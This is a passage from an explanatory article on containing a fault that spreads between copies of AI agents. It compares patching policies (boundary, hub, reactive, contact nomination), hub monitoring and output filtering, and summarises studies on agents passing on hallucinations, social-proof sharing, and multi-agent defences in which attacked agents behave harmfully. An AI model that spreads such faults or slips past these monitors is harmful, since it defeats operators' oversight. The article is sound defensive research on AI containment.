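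Finally, the operator patches copies on the healthy side of the cut, starting with the one with the most links and recalculating after each choice. Any remaining fixes go to neighbours of the copies already chosen.

### Results against three simpler policies

Vuong and colleagues compared this policy with three others. The first patches the copies with the most links. The second patches the copies with the highest eigenvector centrality, a measure that ranks copies highly if their neighbours also have many links. The third, the reactive policy, patches the copies most likely to be affected by time T. The artificial networks had between 1,000 and 8,000 nodes, divided into several communities, with an average of eight links per node.

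With fixes for 20% of nodes, the boundary policy was the best overall. At long delays it sometimes left half as many nodes affected as the reactive policy. On large networks with short delays, the reactive policy did about as well as the boundary policy, because most of the nodes it chose were still healthy when the fix took effect. The two policies based on links alone left up to six times as many nodes affected as the others.

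Most nodes in these community networks have a similar number of links, so the policies based on links had little basis for choosing between them. A network of 4,039 Facebook users, with an average of 44 links each, was a harder test for all the policies. At the longer of the two delays, nearly everyone became affected under the three simpler policies. The boundary policy saved 25% of users when 10% of users received fixes, and 35% when 20% did. Patching the best-connected users worked better than the boundary policy at first, but many more people were affected in the end.

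An average copy in the invented fleet affects others at a rate of 0.6 per day. At that rate, the delays of 15 to 30 time units on the artificial networks correspond to about two to four days, and the longer Facebook delay to about two weeks.

This policy requires the operator to know every link, the rate of spread and which copies were affected first. It also works only if contact is local, because if every copy can meet every other, there is no boundary and the next case can appear anywhere. The two groups of 50,000 copies in the previous section do have a boundary. Without action, the fault takes hold in the second group about six days after detection. If a fix is ready after two days and takes two more to work, an operator with only 50,000 fixes should give them to the second group, even though every known case is in the first.

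### Watching and screening the hubs

Before a fix exists, operators can use the same knowledge of which copies are busy to watch those copies more closely. In the larger uneven fleet, about 170 copies are affected on average when the first report arrives. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance per day of finding an affected copy, but the operator can only afford to run it on a tenth of the fleet. Monitoring a random tenth cuts the average to about 86, while monitoring the busiest tenth, which makes up 53% of early cases, cuts it to 28. If the number of false alarms depends on how many copies the operator monitors, it is about the same either way.

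Operators can also screen the files that the most widely read assistants write, as *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests. At best, this would remove the 69% of transmissions that came from the top fifth of spreaders and lower the early R from 1.66 to about 0.5. The true gain would be smaller because operators have to choose whom to screen in advance, whereas the 69% comes from ranking the assistants afterwards. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the top fifth caused 49% of transmissions, compared with 65 to 80% for the other models. Screening also has to be quick, since the typical contaminated file affected a reader within three steps of its creation.

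Screening the busy copies still helps when it is too late to patch them, because a filter on everything they write stops them from spreading the fault even if they already have it. If operators switch on a perfect filter when the fault has reached 10% of the uneven fleet, and patch no busy copies, the fault reaches 67% of copies. It reaches 83% if they instead give the busy copies a fix that protects against the fault but doesn't remove it. Even a partial filter could be a useful addition to such a fix.

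### Choosing copies without a contact map

Few operators know exactly which copies contact each other, and the pattern may change from day to day, as it did on Moltbook. Even with a complete map, finding the best set of copies to patch is hard, because patching one copy changes how much the others matter. *Network node immunization* (2026) is one of many papers that propose faster, approximate ways to find the nodes whose removal most reduces the network's largest eigenvalue.

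Operators can do well with much less information by choosing random copies and patching one recent contact of each. This finds busy copies more often because they appear in more logs. In the two-type fleet, a random copy's contact is busy 53% of the time. If operators continue until 10% of the fleet has the fix, they will have patched about 46% of the busy copies, and R will be about 0.98, just below the threshold. Patching a random 10% leaves R at 1.55. The method needs only logs of recent contacts, which stay current if the pattern of contacts shifts.

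Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Immunization on Temporal Higher-Order Networks*, tested a similar method on networks whose links change at every step. In their model a fault can pass between two individuals, or within a group of three if two members already have it. Nominating contacts ended outbreaks with far fewer immunisations than random choice, though with more than a method that knew everyone's activity. They found the same pattern on records of real face-to-face contacts.

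Han and colleagues also found that the best individuals to immunise change during an outbreak. Early on, they are those with the most one-to-one contacts. Once many individuals are affected, they are those who meet in groups most often, because groups with two affected members have become common. Delay does more harm in this model than in the compartment models. Immunising a random 33% ended the outbreak if few individuals were affected at the time, but if many were, the fault persisted indefinitely. If copies of an AI system tend to adopt a fault only when several others repeat it, a late rollout could fail in the same way even if it reaches as many copies as an early one.

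Language-model agents respond to how many of their contacts repeat something. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told simulated agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it. Agents that followed 20 accounts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of those accounts (about 30%) had. Agents that followed 152 accounts needed 12 to 18 (8 to 12%). A fault that spreads by this kind of social proof may therefore reach hubs later than one that needs a single contact, which would leave more time to patch them. The experiments used one small model, Mistral 7B, and four posts.

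### The cost of interrupting busy copies

Interrupting the copies most worth patching often does the most harm. In the two-type fleet, stopping the busiest 10% for a restart would interrupt 78% of all contacts, counting those a busy copy sends or receives. If a coordinating agent goes down, its 100 workers may have to wait. Eshghi and colleagues' model includes a penalty for sending a fix but none for disrupting the copy that receives it, so their cut-off times do not account for this disruption.

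Patching in batches reduces the problem. The two-type fleet needs the fix in only 46% of its busy copies, so operators could restart half of the coordinators while the other half cover for them. The outbreak would already be shrinking when the second batch began. This is harder in a small team with a single coordinator, because someone would have to set up a replacement first.

Patching hubs first also conflicts with staged rollout, because a faulty fix would disrupt more work in the busiest copies than in quiet ones. One compromise is to try the fix on a small group of quiet copies for a few hours and then send it to the hubs. In the uneven fleet, where the number of affected copies doubles every ten hours, that number would grow by about 40% during a five-hour trial.

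### Evidence from AI agents

The experiments on patching order used simulated devices, not language models, but several recent studies of AI agents address parts of the question. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that unsupported claims spread least among agents connected in rings and most in networks with hubs, where the hub agents passed them on to large parts of the network. This supports the premise that hubs matter, but the study did not test protecting the hubs first.

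The closest test of targeting studied conventions rather than faults. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that had agreed on one of two words, using response patterns taken from four language models. They then replaced some agents with ones that always used the other word, and measured how many replacements it took to change the whole population's choice. On the most uneven network, the typical share needed was 3% if the replacements were hubs (highly connected agents), 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they were the least connected. These replacements resemble a self-spreading fix more than an ordinary patch, because they convert other agents. If agents do pass on a correction, the results suggest starting it in the hubs.

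Other researchers have tested defences that choose which agents to treat by signs of the fault instead of by their contacts. *PropGuard* (2026) describes a system that traces suspicious messages back through a team of agents, restores the contaminated agents at the source, and reruns the later steps that depended on them. On teams using GPT-4o-mini, the system stopped more attacks than four safety models that judge each message or response separately. *INFA-Guard* (2026) tests a defence on teams arranged as chains, trees, stars and random networks. Without a defence, 18% to 68% of GPT-4o-mini agents behaved harmfully or wrongly after three rounds, depending on the attack.

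Both systems clean up after a fault has spread, and both work within a single team whose messages the defender can read. Neither study limits the number of fixes or includes a delay before they take effect, so they do not show whether a fleet operator should first patch the hubs, the boundary or the copies that already look affected.
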